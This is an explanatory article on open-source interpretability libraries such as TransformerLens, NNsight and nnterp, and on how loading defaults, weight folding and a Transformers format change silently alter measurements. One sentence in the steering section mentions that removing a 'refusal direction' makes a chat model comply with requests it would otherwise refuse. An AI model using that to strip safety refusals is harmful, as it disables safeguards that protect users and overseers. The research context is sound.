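# How open-source tools and community contributions shape interpretability methods

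## What interpretability tools do and where they came from

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. For language models, much of this work is called mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for work on how a model solves a whole class of problems, rather than why it gave one particular answer. In a 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who created one of the field's main software libraries, compared the task to recovering source code from a compiled program. The algorithms inside a language model are learned in training rather than written by engineers, and they are stored in a very large set of numbers called weights. To find out what the weights compute, researchers have to run the model, read the intermediate results, change some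 of them and observe the output.

Interpretability research requires software, and most researchers share the same few packages. Nearly all of these are open source, so anyone may read, copy and alter the code, and outsiders contribute many of the fixes. The packages can affect findings because every measurement passes through them. If a library reads an activation from the wrong place, or changes the model slightly when loading it, the researcher gets a plausible number for something other than what they meant to measure.

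### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard test case, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its attention heads (also twelve per layer in GPT-2 small) assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and copies over a transformed part of their vectors. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

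Neither block overwrites what came before. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, and the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts it into one score, or logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. An activation is any intermediate vector the model computes. Because the blocks only add to the residual stream, a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of each head and each feed-forward block, though layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates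 the arithmetic.

Everything below uses the same example, the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...". In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that readers can run, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a 70 per cent probability of coming next and "John" under 5 per cent. Their logits are 18.09 and 15.35, a gap of 2.74, which corresponds to odds of about fifteen to one. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together pick out the names, detect the repeated one and predict the other.

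### The basic operations

Caching means storing activations while the model runs. For the example sentence, one call returns the logits, the residual stream at every layer and position, the attention weights of all 144 heads, and the model's other activations. Storing all of this quickly fills the memory on larger models, so the libraries also let a researcher select a single activation and stop the run as soon as the model has computed it.

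A hook is a function attached to a point inside the model. The activation goes in, and whatever the function returns goes on to the next step. A hook that returns zeros for one attention head shows whether "Mary" survives without that head, an experiment known as ablation. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* does this to a head in the first layer on a different text, and the model's prediction error rises from 3.999 to 5.453. (The explanation beside the code names head 7, while the code zeroes head 8. In a tutorial this harms nobody, but it is an easy slip to make in an experiment.)

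Activation patching puts an activation from one run into another run. Take a second version of the sentence in which Mary does the giving, so that the right continuation is "John". On that version the logit of "John" exceeds that of "Mary" by 4.276, and on the original it falls short by 2.738. The researcher reruns the original but, at one layer and one position, swaps in the residual stream cached from the second version. If $d$ is the John-minus-Mary difference after the swap, the score is

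$\dfrac{d + 2.738}{4.276 + 2.738}$

so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it carried over the whole difference. Twelve layers and seventeen positions (counting a marker that opens the text) make 204 runs, and the scores form a map. In the early layers only a patch at the giver's name has any effect, which is natural, since the two versions differ nowhere else. Heads in layers 7 and 8, counting from zero, then move the information to the last token, where the model uses it to pick the name.

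Such maps need careful reading. Ferrando and colleagues note that zeros or random noise can push a model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, which is one reason to patch from a matched sentence instead. They also cite work in which later components compensated for the loss of an earlier one, so a head with a small score may still contribute a lot when the model runs normally.

In 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, a way to read a model's state partway through by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. On the example sentence, this gives a ranked list of next words for every layer, so a reader can see at which layer "Mary" reaches the top. The lists make little sense in some models, so other researchers trained a small correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens.

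Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to the residual stream, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha u$, where $u$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The vector is often the average activation over one set of prompts minus the average over a contrasting set. For the sentence about the milk, the two sets could be prompts that call for a woman's name and prompts that call for a man's. Adding the resulting vector at the last token should raise the odds of "Mary", and subtracting it should lower them. The primer lists more consequential published cases. Subtracting a sentiment direction produces text of the opposite sentiment, and removing a "refusal direction" from every component's output makes a chat model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

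Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that the individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything on their own. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, and many researchers suspect that models store more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a longer list $h$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $z$ from that list. Training minimises

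$\lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$

where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt activation, the first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises using many features at once. Applied at the last token of the example, it would replace 768 opaque numbers with a short list of active features, each of which a person can try to label. Researchers have found one in GPT-2 small that belongs to the machinery for copying a name into the output. The copy is never perfect, though. In work that the primer cites, the missing part came to between 1 and 15 per cent of the activation's variance, and it disturbed the model's predictions much more than random noise did. A transcoder is a close relative that imitates the computation of a model layer through sparse features.

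### How shared code works

A repository holds a project's code and the history of every change to it, usually on the website GitHub. Its maintainers can change the code directly and decide what goes in. Everyone else contributes by opening issues or pull requests. An issue is a public post that reports a problem or makes a request. A pull request is a proposed change, which a maintainer may accept, send back or leave unanswered. A release is a numbered version for users to install.

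TransformerLens, the library behind the two notebooks above, is an example of this arrangement. Larson, a software engineer, became its primary maintainer in February 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), an announcement of 17 April, lists the open pull requests and any newly discovered bugs as the coming month's work. The move to 3.0 means that the release removed something users' existing code may depend on, since the project raises the first digit only in that case.

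A fork is a copy of a repository that its owner changes independently of the original. Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer* is a fork of an early version of Nanda's library. The nonprofit added the experiments on the John and Mary task and published the result as a "one-time code drop". On the fork's front page, it directs newcomers to the maintained library and asks for corrections by email or as comments on a pull request, since issues do not work on the fork.

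### From hand-written hooks to a public library

Most research models run in PyTorch, which has its own hooks, and the earliest work of this kind relied on them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual set-up for small models as a notebook with PyTorch hooks. Nanda later described two drawbacks of this method. A PyTorch hook acts on the input or output of a whole module of the model's code, so it can't reach activations in the middle of one. It also stays in place until someone removes it, so a forgotten hook keeps altering later experiments.

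At Anthropic, the pressing problem was model size. A model that needs several computers can't run inside a notebook, and there was no obvious way to adapt the old workflow. Garcon, an internal tool that the company described in December 2021, ran the model on a server with one process per graphics chip and let researchers connect to it from a notebook. It exposed named "probe points" throughout the model. A researcher could attach a short function to a probe point, and the server ran it whenever the computation reached that point. The function could save the activation or replace it. Running the function on the server greatly reduced the amount of data sent to the notebook. For example, to find the texts that most strongly activate a neuron, the function could keep a running top ten over millions of passages and return only those ten.

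Garcon was about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing systems. The team used it for essentially all of its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook, because no one had to wait for a model to load when a server was already running. But Anthropic released only a description of Garcon. The implementation depended heavily on the company's own model code, and Anthropic invited other laboratories to get in touch if they wanted to build something similar.

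Nanda, one of the design's co-authors, brought it to the public after he left Anthropic for independent research and lost access to this kind of tool. On an early package page for TransformerLens, he explains why he wrote a replacement: "I got extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". He writes that good free software existed for training and running models, but very little for examining their internals. This somewhat understates what was available. The primer lists several tools from before 2022, including BertViz (2019), which draws attention weights, and Captum (2020), which scores how much each input word matters. But most of these tools produce displays or scores, and Nanda wanted to access any activation and replace it.

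Nanda published the library in 2022 as EasyTransformer and later renamed it TransformerLens. The renamed version broke older programs, so the package page has instructions for installing the previous one. He credits Garcon for the core features. The main one, the hook point, is Garcon's probe point under another name, and it surrounds a single activation anywhere in a layer. A helper function attaches hooks for one run and then removes them, which prevents most cases where a user forgets to do so. If the run crashes partway through, the hooks stay attached and the user has to remove them manually.

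Nanda also wanted people outside industry laboratories to be able to start doing research, and he argued that many open problems need only a small model in a free online notebook. He wanted researchers to get from an idea to a plot quickly enough for research to "feel like play". Garcon existed to make very large models accessible to a few employees. EasyTransformer borrowed its interface but made small models accessible to anyone.

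Model size was still an unsolved problem for everyone outside the companies. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) observe in *NNsight and NDIF* that most researchers still studied the internals of smaller models only, and that a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory just to load. Their library, NNsight, records a researcher's edits as a graph of operations. By adding one argument to the call, the researcher can send the graph to a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs it on a model already in memory and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. This arrangement is close to Garcon's, except that outsiders can use it.

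### The main tools in 2026

The newer tools serve different purposes. TransformerLens and NNsight remain the general-purpose choices and differ mainly in how much each has relied on the original model code. TransformerLens now loads more than 9,000 models, up from a little over 40 in Nanda's early notebook. pyvene, a library by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, lets researchers save and share a whole scheme of interventions. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a layer on top of NNsight that gives the parts of different models the same names. The NNsight team timed several of the libraries on patching tasks, found comparable speeds, and advises choosing by features and convenience.

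SAELens, a package for sparse autoencoders, took over functions that were removed from TransformerLens in version 2.0. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a feature and the texts that activate it. It also hosts joint work on attribution graphs by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations. These graphs are diagrams of the features that feed into a model's answer to one prompt. Two participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic wrote circuit-tracer, the code for producing them. Hobbyists who steer models on their own machines often start from repeng, by the programmer Theia Vogel, and call steering vectors "control vectors".

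For NNsight, pyvene and nnterp the table gives the year of the paper.

| Tool | Maker | First year | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Neel Nanda; now maintained by Jonah Larson and Bryce Meyer | 2022 | Caches and edits activations through uniform hook points |
| NNsight, with NDIF | Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, led from Northeastern University | 2024 | Edits any PyTorch model, locally or on NDIF's remote servers |
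| pyvene | Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues | 2024 | Describes interventions, including trainable ones, in a form that others can reuse |
| nnterp | Clément Dumas | 2025 | Gives NNsight the same names and checks across model families |
| SAELens | Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin | 2024 | Trains, loads and analyses sparse autoencoders |
| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin | 2023 | Displays features and attribution graphs on the web |
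| circuit-tracer | Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski | 2025 | Computes attribution graphs with transcoders |
| repeng | Theia Vogel | 2024 | Makes control vectors and applies them during text generation |

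## How a library's defaults change what an experiment measures

Two libraries can load the same GPT-2 small, predict "Mary" with the same 70 per cent probability, and still return different activations at every layer. A loading function can run the model's original code or the library's own, and it can leave the weights unchanged or process them first. A researcher who supplies only the model's name gets the maintainers' default for both choices. The maintainers of TransformerLens reversed both defaults in April 2026.

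### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

Researchers get most open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts the weights and publishes the Transformers library, which implements each architecture separately. The implementations don't share a naming scheme. GPT-2's layers are at `model.transformer.h`, while those of Llama, Meta's family of open models, are at `model.model.layers`. Dumas points out that a researcher who studies both may have to maintain two versions of the same experiment.

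TransformerLens 1 and 2 got round this by running every model through the library's own transformer code, HookedTransformer. It loaded the weights from Hugging Face and rearranged them into a common layout, so every model had the same hook names and each attention head's weights sat in their own slice of an array. Because the maintainers controlled the code, they could place a hook point in the middle of an attention computation, or let a researcher start a run at, say, layer 7 with a hand-made activation. Version 2 kept this design when it came out in 2024, and Meyer told users in *TransformerLens 2.0* that not much had changed.

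Somebody had to rewrite each new architecture inside the library and check it against the original, which took labour and always carried a risk that the two would not match. In an update to Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, an appeal to donors to pay for a redesign, Meyer said that version 2 could load 200 models.

A comment under *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* contains a small example of such a mismatch. The post describes a GPT-2 retrained to work without LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each block. The commenter's code for loading this model into TransformerLens has to switch the LayerNorms off again by hand, because the library overwrites the model's own value for ε, the constant that LayerNorm adds before dividing.

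NNsight leaves the Hugging Face code in place and wraps it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe how the library goes through the model's tree of PyTorch modules and wraps each one in an object called an Envoy, which has an input and an output. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations on these, and the original model runs with the operations inserted. The model doesn't have to be a transformer, and the paper cites a study of factual recall in Mamba, which doesn't use attention, as an example.

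Wrapping a model preserves its exact behaviour, but also preserves the irregularities in its code. Some Hugging Face layers return a bare array of numbers and others return a tuple containing the array, so the same line of analysis code can pick out different things. Hugging Face may also change the format at any time. In version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models switched formats, and Dumas reports that many interpretability experiments went wrong without an error message.

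Dumas wrote nnterp to keep the original code and get the common names back. It passes NNsight a dictionary of replacements, so that GPT-2's "h" and Llama's "model.layers" both become "layers", and it adds functions that return the array whether or not the layer wraps it in a tuple. On loading, it runs four checks:

- the outputs have the expected shapes
- the attention weights add up to 1
- an intervention changes the output
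- skipping a layer doesn't break the order of computation

Dumas presents these as sanity checks, which may miss subtler errors. Access to attention weights remains the main weakness. To read them, nnterp has to find a variable in Hugging Face's code that a new release may rename, and the researcher has to switch to a slower attention routine.

TransformerLens 3.0 reaches a similar design from the opposite starting point. Its new class, TransformerBridge, runs the Hugging Face model and accesses its parts through an adapter, which records where the embedding, attention, feed-forward and normalisation modules are in a given architecture. According to the TransformerLens contributors' guide, writing an adapter is mostly bookkeeping. Larson counts 48 supported architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0.

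The bridge also removes the option of starting a run in the middle of the model, because Hugging Face's code now controls the loop over the layers. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* explains that restoring this option would require tampering with Hugging Face's internals. But the bridge can still rewrite the weights on request, which HookedTransformer did on loading and for which nnterp has no equivalent.

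### What weight processing does

Each block of GPT-2 reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $n$ entries and mean $\mu$, LayerNorm computes

$\hat{x} = \dfrac{x - \mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad \text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the model has learned the scale $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ in training. The result goes straight into a matrix $W$ with its own bias $b$. Substituting one into the other gives

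$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \underbrace{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)}_{W'}\,\hat{x} + \underbrace{(b + W\beta)}_{b'}$

The two sides are equal for every $x$, so the library can store $W'$ and $b'$ and drop $\gamma$ and $\beta$. This is called folding. The code has to compute $b'$ before replacing $W$ with $W'$. The developers argue in TransformerLens' *further comments* that it never makes sense to think of $W$ and $\gamma$ as separate objects, since the model only uses their product.

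For example, let $x = (1, 2, 6)$, $\gamma = (2, 1, 0.5)$, $\beta = 0$ and $W = (1, 1, 1)$, with no other bias. The mean is 3, so the centred vector is $(-2, -1, 3)$, and dividing by the standard deviation, 2.16, gives $\hat{x} = (-0.93, -0.46, 1.39)$. Multiplying by $\gamma$ and summing the entries gives the layer's output, about $-1.62$. The folded matrix $W' = (2, 1, 0.5)$ gives the same output when applied directly to $\hat{x}$. The unfolded $W$ gives 0 because the entries of a centred vector always sum to 0, so someone who forgot $\gamma$ would conclude that the layer outputs 0.

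Because $\hat{x}$ sums to zero, adding the same amount to every entry in a row of $W'$ doesn't change the output, so the library also subtracts each row's mean. In the example, $W'$ becomes $(0.83, -0.17, -0.67)$, and the output is still $-1.62$.

The same idea works on the other side, for the matrices that write to the residual stream. Adding a constant to every entry of $x$ raises the mean by that constant, and LayerNorm takes it off again. With $x + 10 = (11, 12, 16)$ the centred vector is $(-2, -1, 3)$ as before. If every block reads through a LayerNorm, no block can ever notice the mean of the residual stream, and the library may remove it at the source:

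$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow \left(I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right) W_{\text{out}}$

It does this for the token and position embeddings and for the output weights and biases of every attention and feed-forward block. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, use the same algebra for speed. They look for places in a network where the preceding linear layers can do LayerNorm's centring, so that an operation that needs less computation can replace LayerNorm.

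The unembedding gets a third kind of centring. If $\ell_v$ is the logit of word $v$, subtracting a number $c$ from every logit leaves the probabilities, which the softmax formula computes, unchanged:

$\dfrac{e^{\ell_v - c}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w - c}} = \dfrac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}$

The library therefore subtracts the average of all the word directions from each one, so that the logits average zero. This changes the model's output logits. In the John and Mary example, skipping this step would shift both names' logits by the same amount, so the gap between them would still be 2.74.

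HookedTransformer also moves the value biases by default. An attention head multiplies the vector at each visible position by a value matrix, adds a value bias $b_V$, and averages the results using its attention weights. Those weights sum to 1, so the bias adds exactly $b_V$ to the average, whatever the text. The library multiplies $b_V$ by the head's output matrix, adds the result to the bias of the whole layer, and sets $b_V$ to zero.

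### Models for which the algebra fails

Every one of these arguments rests on a fact about the architecture, and newer models often break one. Llama and models from the French company Mistral use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean and the bias:

$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \dfrac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2 + \varepsilon}}$

With RMSNorm, folding $\gamma$ into the next matrix still works, because that step never involved the mean. Some models store $\gamma - 1$, so the loader must first add 1 back. Centring does not work, because the mean affects RMSNorm's output. In the three-number example, the layer outputs 1.89 for $x$ and 3.19 for $x + 10$. The model may well use the mean, so removing it would produce a different model. For RMSNorm models, the version 2 source code, as it appears in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, folds only the scale and skips centring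 the writing weights, with a warning.

OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises each block's output instead of its input. The blocks therefore read the residual stream directly, including its mean, and $\gamma$ no longer comes just before the matrix it would be folded into. As of version 3, the old loader switches off both folding and the centring of writing weights for this model, as the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* shows.

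The softmax argument fails for Google's Gemma 2, which passes each logit through $c \tanh(\ell / c)$. This caps the score at $c$ and shrinks large logits more than small ones. With only two words, whose logits are 20 and 10, a cap of 30 gives 17.5 and 9.6, a gap of 7.8. Centring first turns the logits into 5 and $-5$, and the gap after capping grows to 9.9, which makes the odds of the first word over the second about eight times as high. The loader will not centre the unembedding for models with such a cap.

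Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward block with several alternatives, called experts, and send each token to a few of them. The old loader doesn't fold weights for these models. They are also unusually sensitive to rounding, since a tiny error can send a token to a different expert. In tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, the maintainers found that the half-precision logits differed from the original model's with a standard deviation of about 0.002. In TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, they recommend leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision. The old loader gives a similar warning for every model in reduced precision, because the computer has to round each new weight even though folding is mathematically exact.

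These safeguards keep the predictions correct, but they don't protect the analysis. The default had always varied between models, although it looked uniform. A researcher could load GPT-2 and a mixture-of-experts model with the same line of code and get an output matrix that contained $\gamma$ for GPT-2 but not for the mixture-of-experts model. The only sign of the difference was one line in a log.

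### Logit attribution

Logit attribution is the name for splitting a logit into the contributions of single components. Let $u_v$ be the row of the raw output matrix for word $v$, $o_i$ the output of component $i$ with its mean removed, and $s$ the number by which the final LayerNorm divides. The contribution is

$\dfrac{(\gamma \odot u_v) \cdot o_i}{s}$

In a folded model, the library has already stored $\gamma \odot u_v$ as the word's direction, so the analysis code can take it from the matrix and multiply. On raw weights, the same code uses $u_v$ without $\gamma$. For example, the vector $x = (1, 2, 6)$ from above can be split into the components $(0, 0, 3)$ and $(1, 2, 3)$. With the folded matrix, their contributions are $-0.93$ and $-0.69$, which add up to the true value of $-1.62$. With the unfolded matrix, the code computes a contribution of 0 for both components.

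Centring the unembedding matrix matters less here, and its effect depends on the question being asked. Some components raise every logit by a similar amount. Without centring, such a component appears to promote "Mary" even though it promotes every other word about as much. This doesn't affect a researcher who attributes the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits, because anything common to both cancels.

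Folding doesn't make attribution exact, because the divisor $s$ depends on the whole residual stream and the method treats it as fixed. If we remove the component $(0, 0, 3)$ from the example and let LayerNorm compute a new divisor for what remains, the output goes from $-1.62$ to $-1.84$. The component had therefore been raising the output by 0.22, but its attribution was $-0.93$. The attribution has the wrong sign because the component made up so much of the vector. In their note, the developers recommend treating the divisor as a constant for most purposes, but reconsidering this when a circuit supplies a good fraction of the stream's length. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares attribution with a fixed divisor to removal with a new one. The two measures coincide once a model has no LayerNorm, but weight processing can't make them coincide because it leaves the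 division in place.

### Lengths, angles and ablations

The length of a residual-stream vector is an even simpler measurement, and it depends more directly on the loader. The vector $(1, 2, 6)$ has length 6.4 and $(11, 12, 16)$ has length 22.8, but LayerNorm maps both to the same vector. If the writing weights were centred, both would be $(-2, -1, 3)$, with length 3.7. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* studies these lengths, and one commenter on the post credited TransformerLens with making such measurements quick. For a model with LayerNorm, the centred figure is easier to defend because it leaves out a part of the vector that no later block can read, but it differs from the figure an NNsight user gets.

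The angles between vectors also change, sometimes drastically. The cosine similarity between $(1, 2, 6)$ and $(6, 2, 1)$ is 0.39. Adding 10 to every entry of both raises it to 0.95, so the vectors look almost parallel. Centring them gives $-0.79$. A researcher who compares activations, or searches for an activation's nearest neighbours, can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model even though its predictions are unchanged.

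Steering is partly protected from differences in centring. A steering vector is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, so any offset the sets share cancels out, and LayerNorm removes whatever offset is left. But if the researcher first scales the vector to length 1, a leftover offset makes up part of that length, and the same strength setting steers more weakly. A sparse autoencoder has no LayerNorm in front of it, so if it was trained on centred activations, raw ones will contain an offset that was absent from its training data, unless it centres its own input.

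The result of ablating a head depends on where the value biases are stored. Setting the head's output to zero on raw weights also removes the constant that comes from $b_V$, but on processed weights that constant remains because it has moved to the layer's bias. A figure such as the 5.453 in the ablation demo described earlier may therefore differ between the two loaders. Activation patching avoids this because the inserted activation contains the same constant as the one it replaces.

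### The change of defaults in version 3.0

For years, TransformerLens processed a model's weights by default, and users who wanted raw weights had to request them. TransformerBridge keeps the weights raw until the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode`, which applies folding and both kinds of centring and moves the value biases. In the TransformerLens migration guide, the maintainers call this the biggest change in behaviour. Version 3 still includes HookedTransformer with its old defaults, so two loading functions in the same package give different activations for GPT-2. Larson intends to remove HookedTransformer in the next major version.

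The change affects a lot of code. A commenter on the Manifund appeal counted more than 500 public repositories that depended on the package, including some from Meta's research arm and Redwood Research. A notebook from 2024 might load GPT-2, take the direction for "Mary" from the output matrix and multiply it by the output of each head. If its owner updates the loading line to the recommended form but forgets the extra call, the multiplication still runs because the output matrix has the same name and shape. The notebook then draws a bar chart of attributions computed without $\gamma$.

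Whether such a notebook gets that far depends on how it looks up activations. The migration guide says the old hook names work on any bridge, but TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* says they exist only after the extra call. If the latter is right, much old code will stop with an error, which is the better outcome.

The compatibility page matches analyses to three settings. The third is the call's `no_processing=True` option, which registers the old names but leaves the weights unprocessed. The first six rows below come from that page, and the last two follow from the formulas above.

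| Analysis | Setting in version 3.0 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution | Processed | The raw output matrix lacks the final $\gamma$ |
| Logit lens | Processed | Same reason |
| Length of residual-stream vectors | Processed | Removes the mean, which LayerNorm ignores |
| Circuit analysis with the old hook names | Processed | The call registers the names |
| Comparing logits or generated text with Hugging Face | Raw | Processing changes the logits |
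| First test of a new adapter | Old names, raw weights | Separates faults in the adapter from faults in the processing |
| Activation patching, scored by a logit difference | Any | The predictions are the same |
| Setting a head's output to zero | Any, if the researcher reports which | The value bias may or may not disappear |

Some of the page's reasoning needs qualifying. The logit lens requires processed weights only if the code multiplies a middle activation directly by the output matrix. If the code first passes the activation through the model's own final LayerNorm, which applies $\gamma$, raw weights give the right ranking of words. nnterp has a built-in logit lens for unprocessed models. Centring the unembedding causes the mismatch with Hugging Face's logits, as the maintainers explain in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, although the page attributes it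 to folding. Folding changes the logits only through rounding, and comparing log probabilities would remove the shift that centring causes. The row on lengths barely applies to Llama models, because the old loader never centred their writing weights.

The new default matters most for models with LayerNorm, especially GPT-2, which a great deal of published interpretability work used. For models with RMSNorm, the residual stream is the same under either setting, and only the missing $\gamma$ and the shift in the logits remain as differences. Raw weights are probably the better default for a library that now loads thousands of models, because the activations agree with what NNsight and Hugging Face users see, and nobody has to remember which exceptions apply to which architectures. Old analysis code that was right under the old default now needs one more line. Naming only "TransformerLens" in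 a methods section is no longer enough to determine the numbers, so the section also has to give the version, the loading function and the processing flags.

The bridge kept HookedTransformer's default of putting a special marker in front of any input passed as text, even for most models that never saw one there in training. The maintainers explain that attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and that the model processes the first real word less well if it occupies that position. The marker shifts every later token by one position, and the maintainers trace most off-by-one errors to it. The bridge doesn't add the marker when it generates text, because an unexpected marker can make the output worse. A researcher who reads activations in one call and generates text in another may therefore be studying two slightly different inputs. Loading the raw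 weights doesn't fix this, because the mismatch is in the tokens.

Checking whether a result depends on weight processing takes a few minutes on a small model. Compatibility mode overwrites the weights and can't be undone, so the researcher has to load the model twice, process one copy and run the analysis on both. If the results differ, the researcher can find the step responsible by turning on the flags one at a time, each on a fresh copy. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* describes how large a difference rounding can explain. In 32-bit arithmetic, the bridge's outputs for GPT-2-style models usually match Hugging Face's to within 0.00005, and the maintainers treat any difference above 0.0001 as suspicious. In the 16-bit format that many people use for larger models, differences of up to 0.01 are normal.

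## How errors are found and repaired, and who does the work

A silent bug is usually found when someone compares two numbers that should match and sees that they don't. Most of the people who notice are users in the middle of an experiment, and a few maintainers then have to find time to fix it.

### The change in Transformers 4.54

Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, each layer of a Llama or Qwen model returned a tuple, a short fixed list whose first item was the layer's activation array. Since 4.54, the layer returns just the array. Interpretability code commonly used `output[0]` to get the array from the tuple. When the output is already an array, PyTorch runs the same expression without an error and returns the array's first slice.

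Suppose a researcher runs eight prompts of 17 tokens each through Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 entries. The activation array measures 8 × 17 × 4,096. In the old format `output[0]` is that whole array. In the new format it is a 17 × 4,096 array that belongs to the first prompt, and the other seven prompts are missing. What happens next depends on the rest of the line:

| Code after `output[0]` | Old format | New format |
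|---|---|---|
| `[:] = 0` | Zeroes the layer's output for all eight prompts | Zeroes it for the first prompt only |
| `[:] += v` | Steers all eight prompts | Steers the first prompt only |
| `.mean(0)` | Averages over the prompts | Averages over the tokens of the first prompt |
| `[:, -1]` | Takes the last token's vector from each prompt | Takes one number, the last entry, from each token of the first prompt |
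| `[:, -1, :]` | Takes the last token's vector from each prompt | Stops with an error |

Only the last line raises an error, because it indexes three dimensions of an array that has two. In the steering example, the average effect over the batch would shrink to about an eighth, and the researcher could reasonably conclude that the vector is weak. The edits in the first two rows would also pass a quick check on a single prompt, because in a batch of one the first slice is the whole batch.

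Hugging Face made the change while simplifying its code. The release notes, Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, describe how the developers moved the handling of attention weights and hidden states from the models' main functions into a shared utility. A layer that no longer returns attention weights doesn't need to return a tuple, which is probably why the developers removed it. The six breaking changes listed in the notes don't include the format of layer outputs. Someone who calls the whole model gets the same outputs as before, so the change was arguably internal from Hugging Face's side, but interpretability researchers work on those internals.

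The same kind of mismatch was obvious in the other direction. NVIDIA publishes an example program that puts the company's own layer into a Llama model. The example stopped working because that layer still returned a tuple, while the surrounding Hugging Face code now required an array. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repaired the example, and NVIDIA merged it within three weeks. The pull request dates the Hugging Face change to version 4.57 instead of 4.54, perhaps because the contributor met the problem there.

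Documentation took longer to update. In April 2026, NNsight's guide for AI coding agents still used `output[0]` to read a GPT-2 layer, with a code comment that GPT-2's blocks return tuples. By June, the NNsight package page described a GPT-2 block as returning a plain array, while attention modules still return a tuple and need the index. Anyone who copies the older line into an up-to-date installation will edit only the first prompt in the batch.

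Dumas reports that nnterp's loading checks caught the Llama and Qwen change on the first day. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* gives the required shape of every layer output as batch size by sequence length by hidden size. When a model loads, nnterp runs it and compares its layer outputs with that shape. An array that has lost its batch dimension fails the check, and the user gets an error message before the experiment starts. Code that reads layers through nnterp's own functions, which handle both formats, needs no change.

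A shape check can't catch an error that doesn't change the shape. For example, nnterp's developers warn that a model may alter its attention weights after nnterp reads them, so the user sees weights that the model never applied. Some checks also don't run if the user delays loading the model's weights. nnterp also displays a warning if its developers haven't tested the user's combination of Transformers and NNsight versions.

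Dumas doesn't name any of the experiments that went wrong. To check whether a published figure is wrong, a reader would need the code that read the layer and the version of Transformers it ran on.

A bug that appears when using nnterp can come from nnterp, NNsight or Transformers, so locating it takes some work. In nnterp's readme, Dumas asks people to reduce the problem to a minimal example, write the same example in plain NNsight, and check that Transformers can load the model. If the NNsight version fails too, they should report the bug to NNsight.

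### Bugs in a library's own copy of a model

A library that runs its own transformer code, as TransformerLens 1 and 2 did, doesn't depend on what a Hugging Face layer returns, but it may implement the model incorrectly. Larson describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as "a latent source of bugs". TransformerLens has had several such bugs, and outside contributors made many of the repairs.

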